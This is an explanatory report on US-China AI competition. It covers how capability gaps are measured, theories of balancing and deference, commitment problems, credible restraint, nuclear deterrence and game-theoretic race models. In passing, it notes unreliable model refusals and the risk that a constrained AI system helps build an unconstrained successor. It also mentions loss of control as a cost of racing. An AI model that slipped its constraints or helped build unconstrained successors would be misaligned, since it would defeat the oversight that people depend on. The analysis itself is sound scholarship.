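# How National Leaders Perceive AI Competition and Whether They Defer to a Dominant Rival

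## What an AI lead is, and how a trailing state can respond

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and both governments treat progress in AI as a matter of national power. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. A leader who comes to believe that the rival is ahead can spend more to catch up, bargain, sabotage the rival's work, look for a protector, or give way. The choice depends partly on the real gap between the two countries and partly on how large leaders believe it is. The real and perceived gaps can differ a good deal because there is no agreed way to measure AI progress.

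No leader has yet faced a rival with undisputed dominance in AI, so any claim about how leaders would behave in that position is an inference from theory, older technologies or today's milder competition.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though authors set different thresholds for it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the frontier companies think superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. (Since 2026 President Trump has also used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.) A first-mover advantage is the gain from reaching a capability before a rival,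 and it may be brief or lasting. A decisive strategic advantage is far larger, giving one state enough power to secure its preferred outcomes over all others and keep that position.

### The capability gap

The most quoted figure for the gap between American and Chinese models is 2.7%. It comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The report concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". The figure is based on votes from the Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The votes are used to give each model a rating like a chess player's. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, was rated 1,503, and Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was rated 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower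 rating.

The percentage lead means very little, because ratings of this type have no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, yet it would reduce the American lead to 1.6%. The gap in points is more informative. Under the standard chess formula, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is its lead in points. The American lead of 39 points gives about 56%. In May 2023, as Fortune (2026) recounts from the same report, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, a gap that gives about 85%. Ordinary users' preference for American models has therefore shrunk a great deal. For comparison, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in March was 22 points. But voters judge answers to the kind of question that people bring to a chatbot, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that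 a high place on the Arena partly reflects tuning for the Arena.

Other organisations measure the gap in time, by counting the months between when leading models first reached a level of performance and when a trailing model matched it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures the gap in hacking skill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, evaluates individual Chinese models, as in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier test. Several of these estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained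 parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent of these.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese with American models, all-round index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, all-round index | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
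| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, all-round | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months all-round, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Each of these only approximates the gap between the countries. Comparing open and closed models is only roughly the same as comparing China and the United States. The leading open-weight models of 2026 have come from Chinese companies, but OpenAI and Google also publish open weights, and Alibaba offers some of its models only as a service. The best Chinese model on the Arena in March was closed, and it scored ten points higher than the open-weight leader, Z.ai's GLM-5. Outsiders also usually cannot test models that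 a company has not released.

The British estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag combines two results. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI regards the network attack as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against applying either result to skills other than hacking. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

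A lag in months can also understate how far a trailing developer still has to go. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows this with a different composite score. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. Similarly, Epoch equates eight index points with a four-month lag, but that is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

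The size of the measured lead also depends on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of advanced school mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. The mathematics problems are now too easy to separate the two, and public questions can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

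The testers have interests too. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI's private software test put it well below the older Opus 4.6. When CAISI reported in the spring that China was falling further behind, The Decoder wrote that the centre probably has a political agenda. This caution is fair, but on short hacking tasks the British institute matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model as CAISI did.

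Different tests of the same model can give very different pictures of the American lead, and a minister who hears about only one can badly misjudge it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, is an example. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, based on Arena results for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. That month, two government institutes tested the model's hacking ability and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

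### Computing power, adoption and military use

The United States is far ahead in computing power. Segal puts its share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the output of the linked chips that train and run AI models) at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* notes that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison.

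Computing power is only an input to AI capability, however, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of it. They may use their chips better, learn from American models, or both. The shortage may also matter more later, by limiting how many users China can serve or how many automated workers it can run at once, which a test of one model cannot measure.

China, whose leaders emphasise AI adoption more, may be ahead in spreading AI across its economy, but the evidence is indirect. Stanford HAI puts organisational adoption of AI at 88%, but a single figure cannot be used to rank two countries. Robot numbers are one proxy for adoption. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to CIW, and for more than nine-tenths of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to a Chatham House estimate reported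 by MyJoyOnline. Many factory robots repeat one fixed movement and need no frontier AI, so these figures are a better measure of industrial strength than of AI adoption. China also files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, The Next Web (2026) reports, but CIW adds that American patents receive more than half of later citations.

There is no common measure for comparing American and Chinese military use of AI, since the American evidence concerns use in war and the Chinese evidence concerns organisation for it. Segal writes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran, even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Beijing has a policy of military-civil fusion, which moves civilian technology quickly into the armed forces, and Segal counts the Party's settled authority over Chinese firms as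 an advantage.

A leader can therefore find a figure to support almost any view of the AI balance. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot". That is true of chips but doubtful for chatbots. Americans also disagree about how large a lead would be enough.

### A race with a finish, or a long contest

How much a lead of several months matters depends on the kind of competition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance and compares it to the space race. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls this model breakaway dominance, the idea that whoever masters AI first gains every other kind of power, as Britain did from the industrial revolution. Drexel thinks neither side is likely to gain such a lead, because Chinese laboratories follow so closely. He notes that many of the atomic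 bomb's developers expected a lasting American advantage, but the monopoly ended after four years.

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), makes a fuller case against the race metaphor. They argue that AI has no end point like the Moon landing, and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up the follower. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without disclosing its method. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model too. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

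Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and skills that rivals cannot get from reading a paper. The American lead in computing power depends on such lithography machines, so it may last much longer than the lead in methods, which looks hard to protect.

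The harder objection is that an AI good enough to do AI research could improve itself recursively, so a small lead would compound. Segal warns that middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China at the AI frontier, would then never catch up. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that a rival would close the gap in the long run once its own systems began to improve themselves. They grant that in the meantime a state could "win" for good by using its temporary advantage to conquer the competitor, wreck its research or threaten it into permanent subordination. They call that a moral abomination and doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. The dispute is over whether a lead compounds and whether a brief one lasts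 long enough for the leader to do something irreversible, and benchmark scores do not resolve either question.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American security circles are preparing for a sprint to AGI when they are really in a "diffusion marathon", in which the country that spreads AI most widely does best. "AI isn't the moon landing," the China analyst Lizzi Lee said in an article carried by MyJoyOnline. In her view, China could gain great leverage by making capable AI cheap and ubiquitous, even if the United States stays ahead at the frontier. Recent evidence supports the marathon view better than the sprint view, but it comes from a period when American companies sold access to most of their best models. If they kept those models to themselves, followers would have less to copy, and the lag could grow.

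If AI competition is a long contest, being seven months behind is a minor problem, and a trailing state loses little by being patient. But if there is a finish line and the rival is near it, seven months could decide the outcome, and desperate measures begin to look reasonable to the trailing state.

### What a trailing state can do

The most common response is to compete. International relations scholars call this balancing, which means countering a stronger state by building up one's own strength or joining others against it. Chinese companies have invested, done more with fewer chips and, by American accounts, copied American models. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's charge that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its models.

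A state can also negotiate. MyJoyOnline reports that before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a way to notify authorities of serious AI incidents. Bargains over the lead itself face a commitment problem, meaning that a deal fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour it later. A weaker side that expects this may turn to sabotage or to preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Arbel and Tokson, who call such an attack "preemptive", write that a state that believes its rival is about to acquire a superweapon might judge that a strike with existing weapons, perhaps nuclear ones, offers better odds than waiting.

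Middle powers can hedge, keeping ties with both rivals so as not to depend on either. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among those that hope to reduce their dependence on Washington and Beijing by holding some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. Middle powers can also align with the stronger state, which scholars call bandwagoning. Dependence carries risks, and Segal notes that the big technology companies could cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

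The remaining response is deference, which means giving way on a matter the state would otherwise contest, because it judges the rival too strong to resist. Alignment and deference can overlap, but they differ. A government may buy American AI and accept American export rules to avoid deferring to China.

### How to recognise deference

Deference is partly a matter of motive, and leaders have good reason to hide it at home and sometimes to feign it abroad. Conduct is a better guide than speeches. Four kinds of act would count as evidence:

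- The state ends or caps a frontier AI programme that it could afford to continue, and the rival accepts no matching limit.
- It accepts the rival's rules after opposing them, for example the rival's safety standards, its inspectors in domestic data centres, or its say over who may train large models.
- It drops its countermeasures, such as a domestic chip industry meant to free it from the rival's export controls.
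- It concedes a separate dispute, over territory or trade, and officials' private records cite the AI gap as the reason.

The first test's condition about a state's means is important because a middle power without the chips to train a frontier model is not deferring to anyone when it doesn't train one.

Three other kinds of behaviour look like deference from outside. In the first, a state does not want what its rival is pursuing. If a government cares about AI in factories and hospitals and doubts that AGI is near, its failure to start a crash programme for AGI is not evidence that it fears the rival. What the government sought before the gap opened shows whether it gave up a goal or never had it.

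A trailing state may also compete by waiting. It avoids confrontation, lets provocations pass and perhaps even praises the rival's rules while it buys chips, builds power stations and trains engineers. Its budgets and construction are more reliable evidence of this strategy than its diplomacy. So is its conduct once the gap narrows, because a state that was only waiting will reopen the issues it had dropped.

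Cooperation for mutual gain is the easiest of the three to mistake for submission, because it can involve real limits on a state's own programme. Drexel describes how Washington and Moscow both came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to themselves and built controls against it while continuing their own arms race. The United States also used limits on the number of weapons to pursue better ones at lower cost. A similar agreement on AI would be evidence of deference only if one side accepted limits that the other refused, or signed terms it had rejected when it still thought it was level with its rival.

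## Why states resist or yield to a stronger rival

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states usually balance against a rising power or bandwagon with it. Schweller (1994) points out in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that most theorists expected balancing, while most strategists feared or hoped for bandwagoning. In 1947, for example, Dean Acheson warned the US cabinet that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe. The answer matters to a country that leads in AI because its success will create opponents if states balance and attract followers if they bandwagon.

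### Balancing against threats

Stephen Walt is the best-known defender of the view that states mostly balance. He argued that they respond to threat, which in Schweller's summary combines a state's total power, its nearness, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. A government can therefore side with the stronger of two powers if the weaker one is closer or seems more hostile. *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (Walt, 1985) also argues that states should act early, because a state that lets a potential hegemon grow too strong risks its own survival. Allying with the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence".

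An AI lead would increase a rival's total power and, through hacking and autonomous weapons, its offensive capability. Hacking also makes distance matter less. If Walt is right, the more threatening an American lead looked to Beijing, the harder Beijing would work against it, and its beliefs about American intentions would matter as much as its estimate of how far behind it was. A government that trails both countries would choose sides mainly by which one it feared more. Japan could join the United States, the stronger of the two, and still be balancing against China if it feared China more.

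Weak states are the main exception. Those with fragile institutions or little ability to mobilise their economies are likely to bandwagon, because they can add little to an opposing coalition and have much to lose by provoking the stronger side. Kenneth Waltz, whose theory Walt revised, thought the weak often hold back simply because "it is not sensible to tangle with" the strong. This comes close to deference, and it rests on the belief that resistance would change nothing.

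For *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states allied against threatening powers more often than they allied with them. But during the Cold War, a government that felt threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. If a single state dominated AI, there might be no second protector, so Walt's findings may overstate how much balancing to expect.

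Robert Kaufman argued against Walt that the democracies of the 1930s balanced late and badly against Hitler, although the danger was plain. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. If Walt is right, a slow response to a rival's lead may reflect doubt about its intentions rather than submission. Another critic, Steven David, observed that leaders of fragile states sometimes appease a foreign power to survive against enemies at home. A ruler who needed a foreign government's surveillance software to stay in office might accept that government's terms whatever the size of its AI lead.

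### Bandwagoning for gain

Schweller thinks both sides of this debate wrongly treated bandwagoning as giving in to a threat. In his account, states balance to avoid losses but usually bandwagon to make gains, so a state may join the stronger side without feeling threatened.

A government behind in AI might align with the leader because it expects the leader to win and to share the benefits, such as cheap models, a supply of chips or new data centres. Such a government gives way on nothing it wanted to contest, so its alignment is poor evidence of deference, and it may leave when the benefits end. However, Walt found little support for the idea that economic and military aid determines who allies with whom, which suggests some caution about how far benefits can secure loyalty.

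Some states neither resist a stronger rival nor yield to it. Schweller calls this underbalancing in *Unanswered Threats*. A state underbalances when it fails to notice a dangerous threat, decides not to react, or reacts weakly. He finds this most likely in fragmented states whose elites face domestic political constraints. A divided government could therefore do little about a rival's AI programme even if it never judged the rival too strong to resist.

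### A lead too large to challenge

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity, a system with one state far stronger than the rest, is both durable and peaceful. Many scholars had expected other powers to combine against the United States after the Soviet collapse left it without an equal. Wohlforth argued that such balancing makes sense only if it has some chance of working. When no plausible coalition can match the leader's power, a challenger suffers for opposing the leader and gains little. He thought the main danger to the system was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

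Of these theories, this one comes closest to predicting that major powers will defer. It depends on leaders believing that the gap is too wide to close, and Chinese leaders who measure their lag in months have little reason to believe that. American superiority in the 1990s also covered military, economic and technological power together, whereas a lead in AI models is only one element of power. An AI lead would discourage balancing in the same way only if it extended to the other elements, or if the leading country pulled away so fast that followers stopped catching up.

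Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, treat the absence of a coalition against the United States as a puzzle for balance-of-power theory, which predicts that concentrated power will provoke a counterweight. Other states may have judged the United States too strong to oppose, or they may not have found it threatening, as Walt's theory would suggest. Only the first explanation involves deference, and alliance patterns alone cannot distinguish between the two.

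### How leaders misread each other

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which states that want only to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race. When one state builds up its defences, its neighbour cannot tell whether the new forces are for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms too. Each may come to fear that if it waits, it will face a stronger enemy later.

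Sarah Kreps applies it to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Governments could count missiles during the Cold War, she writes, but progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. On this view, a state that is behind will tend to resist, perhaps too much, because it assumes the worst about its rival's capabilities and intentions.

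Leaders can also misjudge who controls a rival's AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman skill at the board game Go. These writers treated the abilities of its developer, Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by a private company.

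Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster progress would be safer if rivals could follow it through published test results and visible computing capacity. She also hopes that AGI would help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate.

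Her argument depends on a degree of openness that competition discourages. Kreps concedes that a state which discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may lose out, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps also places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the murky period would be short anyway, so states would gain less by hurrying through it.

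### Why yielding can be unsafe

Two states can agree exactly on who is ahead and still fail to reach a bargain. The explanation is the commitment problem, which is most closely associated with the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. A simple example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose two states dispute an asset that brings in 100 a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning the full 1,000, and the war would cost each side 50. Each side's expected gain from war is therefore 500 minus 50, or 450. Splitting the income evenly would give each side 500, so both prefer to share.

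Now suppose both sides know that one will become much stronger after the first year, leaving the other with one chance in ten of winning a war. With nine years of income left, war would then be worth only 40 to the weaker side (a tenth of 900, minus 50), so the stronger side would not need to offer more than that. It can promise today to keep splitting the income, but it will have no reason to keep the promise later. Even if the stronger side gives up all of the first year's 100, the weaker side can count on at most 140 in total, with 40 coming after that year, compared with the 450 it expects from fighting now. The weaker side does better to fight, even though neither side has misread anything and both would prefer a lasting even split.

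In the same example, yielding becomes sensible once the shift has happened, because the weaker side can then gain only 40 by fighting and should accept anything better. A state might therefore resist fiercely while a rival is opening an AI lead and give way once that lead is overwhelming. Yielding also makes more sense when war would be more destructive. If each side lost 500 by fighting, as it might in a nuclear war, attacking early would be worth nothing, and even a poor bargain would look better.

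### Whether Washington could promise restraint

A government that feared an American breakthrough would feel safer giving way if the United States could bind itself not to abuse its position. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, examine whether and how Washington could credibly promise not to engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival.

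Two problems make it hard for an adversary to trust that the United States will remain restrained. The power-shift problem is that conduct and incentives that restrain the United States today may not restrain it once AI has made it vastly stronger. A penalty that seems huge now could be trivial to a country with an AI-driven economic boom. The type-shift problem is that US intentions may change, because officials leave office and those who stay may change their minds. An adversary could believe that the current president is sincere and still expect overwhelming power to make him or his successors more aggressive.

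States often try to prove their intentions through costly signals, actions that a state with different intentions would not find worth taking. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness after an AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may care less about its reputation abroad |
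| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid being attacked first |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | An aggressive state would pay this as well |
| Reducible cost | Now, with money back for good conduct | Assets held by a third party | The sum may be small beside the gains from domination |

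The examples of mobilising troops and keeping a foreign base come from older work on how states show they are willing to fight. Patell and Guest use a simple game to demonstrate that it is harder for a state to show it will hold back. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

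A pledge that ties A's hands can keep the peace in this game only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive A would gain from domination. The penalty protects B, but B learns nothing about A's character, because aggressive and restrained states both make the pledge. The exception is when an aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, in which case a pledge can separate the two types. Sunk costs do not keep the peace. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to incur them, since avoiding an early attack gives it the chance to dominate later.

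Washington could also try to use what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees to remove the option of trampling. It might build AI systems that cannot design devastating weapons, or that refuse to. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and an adversary would have to confirm both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Ordinary scientific research by AI could still produce weapons, and a constrained system might help build an unconstrained successor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the RAND and Perry World House volume that checking is hard because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets.

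Patell and Guest suggest housing many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. They acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

A more hopeful argument is that uncertainty may keep adversaries from starting a preventive war. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Suppose a leader gives each of these possibilities a 50% chance, assuming the one before it holds. The chance of being trampled is then one in eight, so a preventive war makes sense only if being trampled would be more than eight times as bad as the war. If American assurances halved the last of the three chances, the threshold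 would rise to sixteen times. A promise can therefore prevent a war even if it is far from fully credible. It may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

Patell and Guest's argument seems to contradict Kreps, who regards uncertainty as the main source of danger, because they are describing different leaders. A leader who weighs the odds will find an uncertain threat less alarming than a certain one, but a leader who responds as Jervis described will treat any threat that can't be ruled out as if it were real. Patell and Guest's case for restraint works much better with the first kind of leader.

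### Whether an AI lead would let a state dictate terms

All of this would matter less if no state could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The best-known argument that one could is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

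Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents too. He says better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Aschenbrenner also makes an unusually direct prediction that China will defer. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he writes, China will know that its only option is to negotiate. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on its spread and common safety rules. He does not explain why China would trust a promise that the United States no longer had to keep, and he acknowledges that the losing side might try to sabotage the leader as a last resort.

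In the 2025 volume, Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. To escape retaliation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together under real conditions. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole plan would succeed only about 37% of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker could not reliably know by how much.

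The defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive an attack. Fearon says its options include decoys, random movements, command systems cut off from outside networks, and bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. He also relays a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no hostile navy could follow. Patell and Guest likewise think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. They cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and a separate paper by Mitre and co-authors, on the demanding technical conditions a state would have to meet before it could ignore retaliation.

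Fearon's favourite example is North Korea. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear programme. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the stakes matters at least as much as which is stronger. A nuclear-armed state that was far behind in AI would therefore have little reason to yield when its survival was at stake, though it might lose marginal territory. States without nuclear weapons would be much more exposed.

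The weak point in this argument is timing. Fearon's countermeasures take years to build, and he accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed before the defender has adjusted. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in detecting submarines tenfold by 2030. By 2040, detection would have advanced as far as it would in a century at today's pace, while a navy would still be receiving submarines designed on the assumption of slower progress. This is a thought experiment from a company that sells AI, and it leaves out how AI might help hide submarines. Still, it shows how a defence that is sound in the long run could fail for a few years.

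On present evidence, Fearon's argument is stronger, because the attacker must succeed almost completely on the first attempt and Aschenbrenner's case depends on technologies that nobody has built. Leaders may see it differently, however, and fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 volume, argues that peace depends more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on what it can do.

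The national security leaders Pruet and colleagues interviewed had no settled view of AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said decision-makers were torn between claims that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers". Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may not feel cornered by an American breakthrough. They might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory, or expect China to copy the technology and put it to better use.

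## Formal models of an AI race and of preventive attack

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when two countries would race for AGI, hold back or attack each other. These models are useful for showing which beliefs lead to which choice, and a small change in a belief often reverses the choice. They can't predict what a particular president will do.

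### A race between equals

In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the think tank RAND devised in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the puzzle to two countries. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means going faster and spending less effort on safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

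- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. Two countries going at the same pace have even chances.
- c is the cost of a more dangerous AGI, through misuse, loss of control or war. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

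If the rival stays at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also brings a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries then accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if both had held back.

If both countries are already holding back and c is larger than the gain, neither has a reason to accelerate. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slows down alone still incurs c and is more likely to come second. Game theorists call this a coordination game, since each side wants to do whatever the other does. The table shows both cases with invented numbers. A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, so accelerating alone is worth 20 before accounting for the risk.

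| A country's payoff | Risk cost c = 10 | Risk cost c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Restraint can be rational even when the risk is smaller than the prize. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second here, but a risk cost just above 20 is enough to justify restraint, because accelerating improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. Even then, a leader will hold back only if he believes the other side is doing so. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification, the means for each country to check the other's programme.

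A single decision is unrealistic, so in another version of the model the countries choose every round, with some chance each time that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both earn ordinary returns from better AI. In the simplest form of this version, each country picks one pace and keeps to it. With the numbers above and c at 10, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as steady development yields at least about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it must yield at least 10 more. A leader who thinks AGI is close is therefore much harder to hold to an agreement than one who thinks it is decades away.

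It is not obvious why a country would do better before AGI arrives by going slowly than by rushing ahead alone. Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can punish each other, for example by agreeing that one act of acceleration ends restraint for good. If AGI is also unlikely enough in any one round, restraint requires only that the countries do better when both develop steadily than when both race. This punishment works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

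The model is of little use for understanding a country that is behind, because it treats the two countries as identical. Its assumptions also rule out deference. Once the rival accelerates, both countries already face the shared danger, so a country that holds back gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. One side would race while the other held back only if, among other conditions, the slower country were more likely to win, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic. Their suggestions for future work include unequal payoffs, differing perceptions and an advantage to coming second.

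### When sabotage is an option

Real governments can also interfere with a rival's programme. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes that option in a model of the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage because each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Root then adds AGI-derived "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable.

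The effect of repetition is surprising, since Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play could support restraint. Evidently, repetition alone does not favour peace. By their own account, both countries go back to racing when they know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both race in it, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

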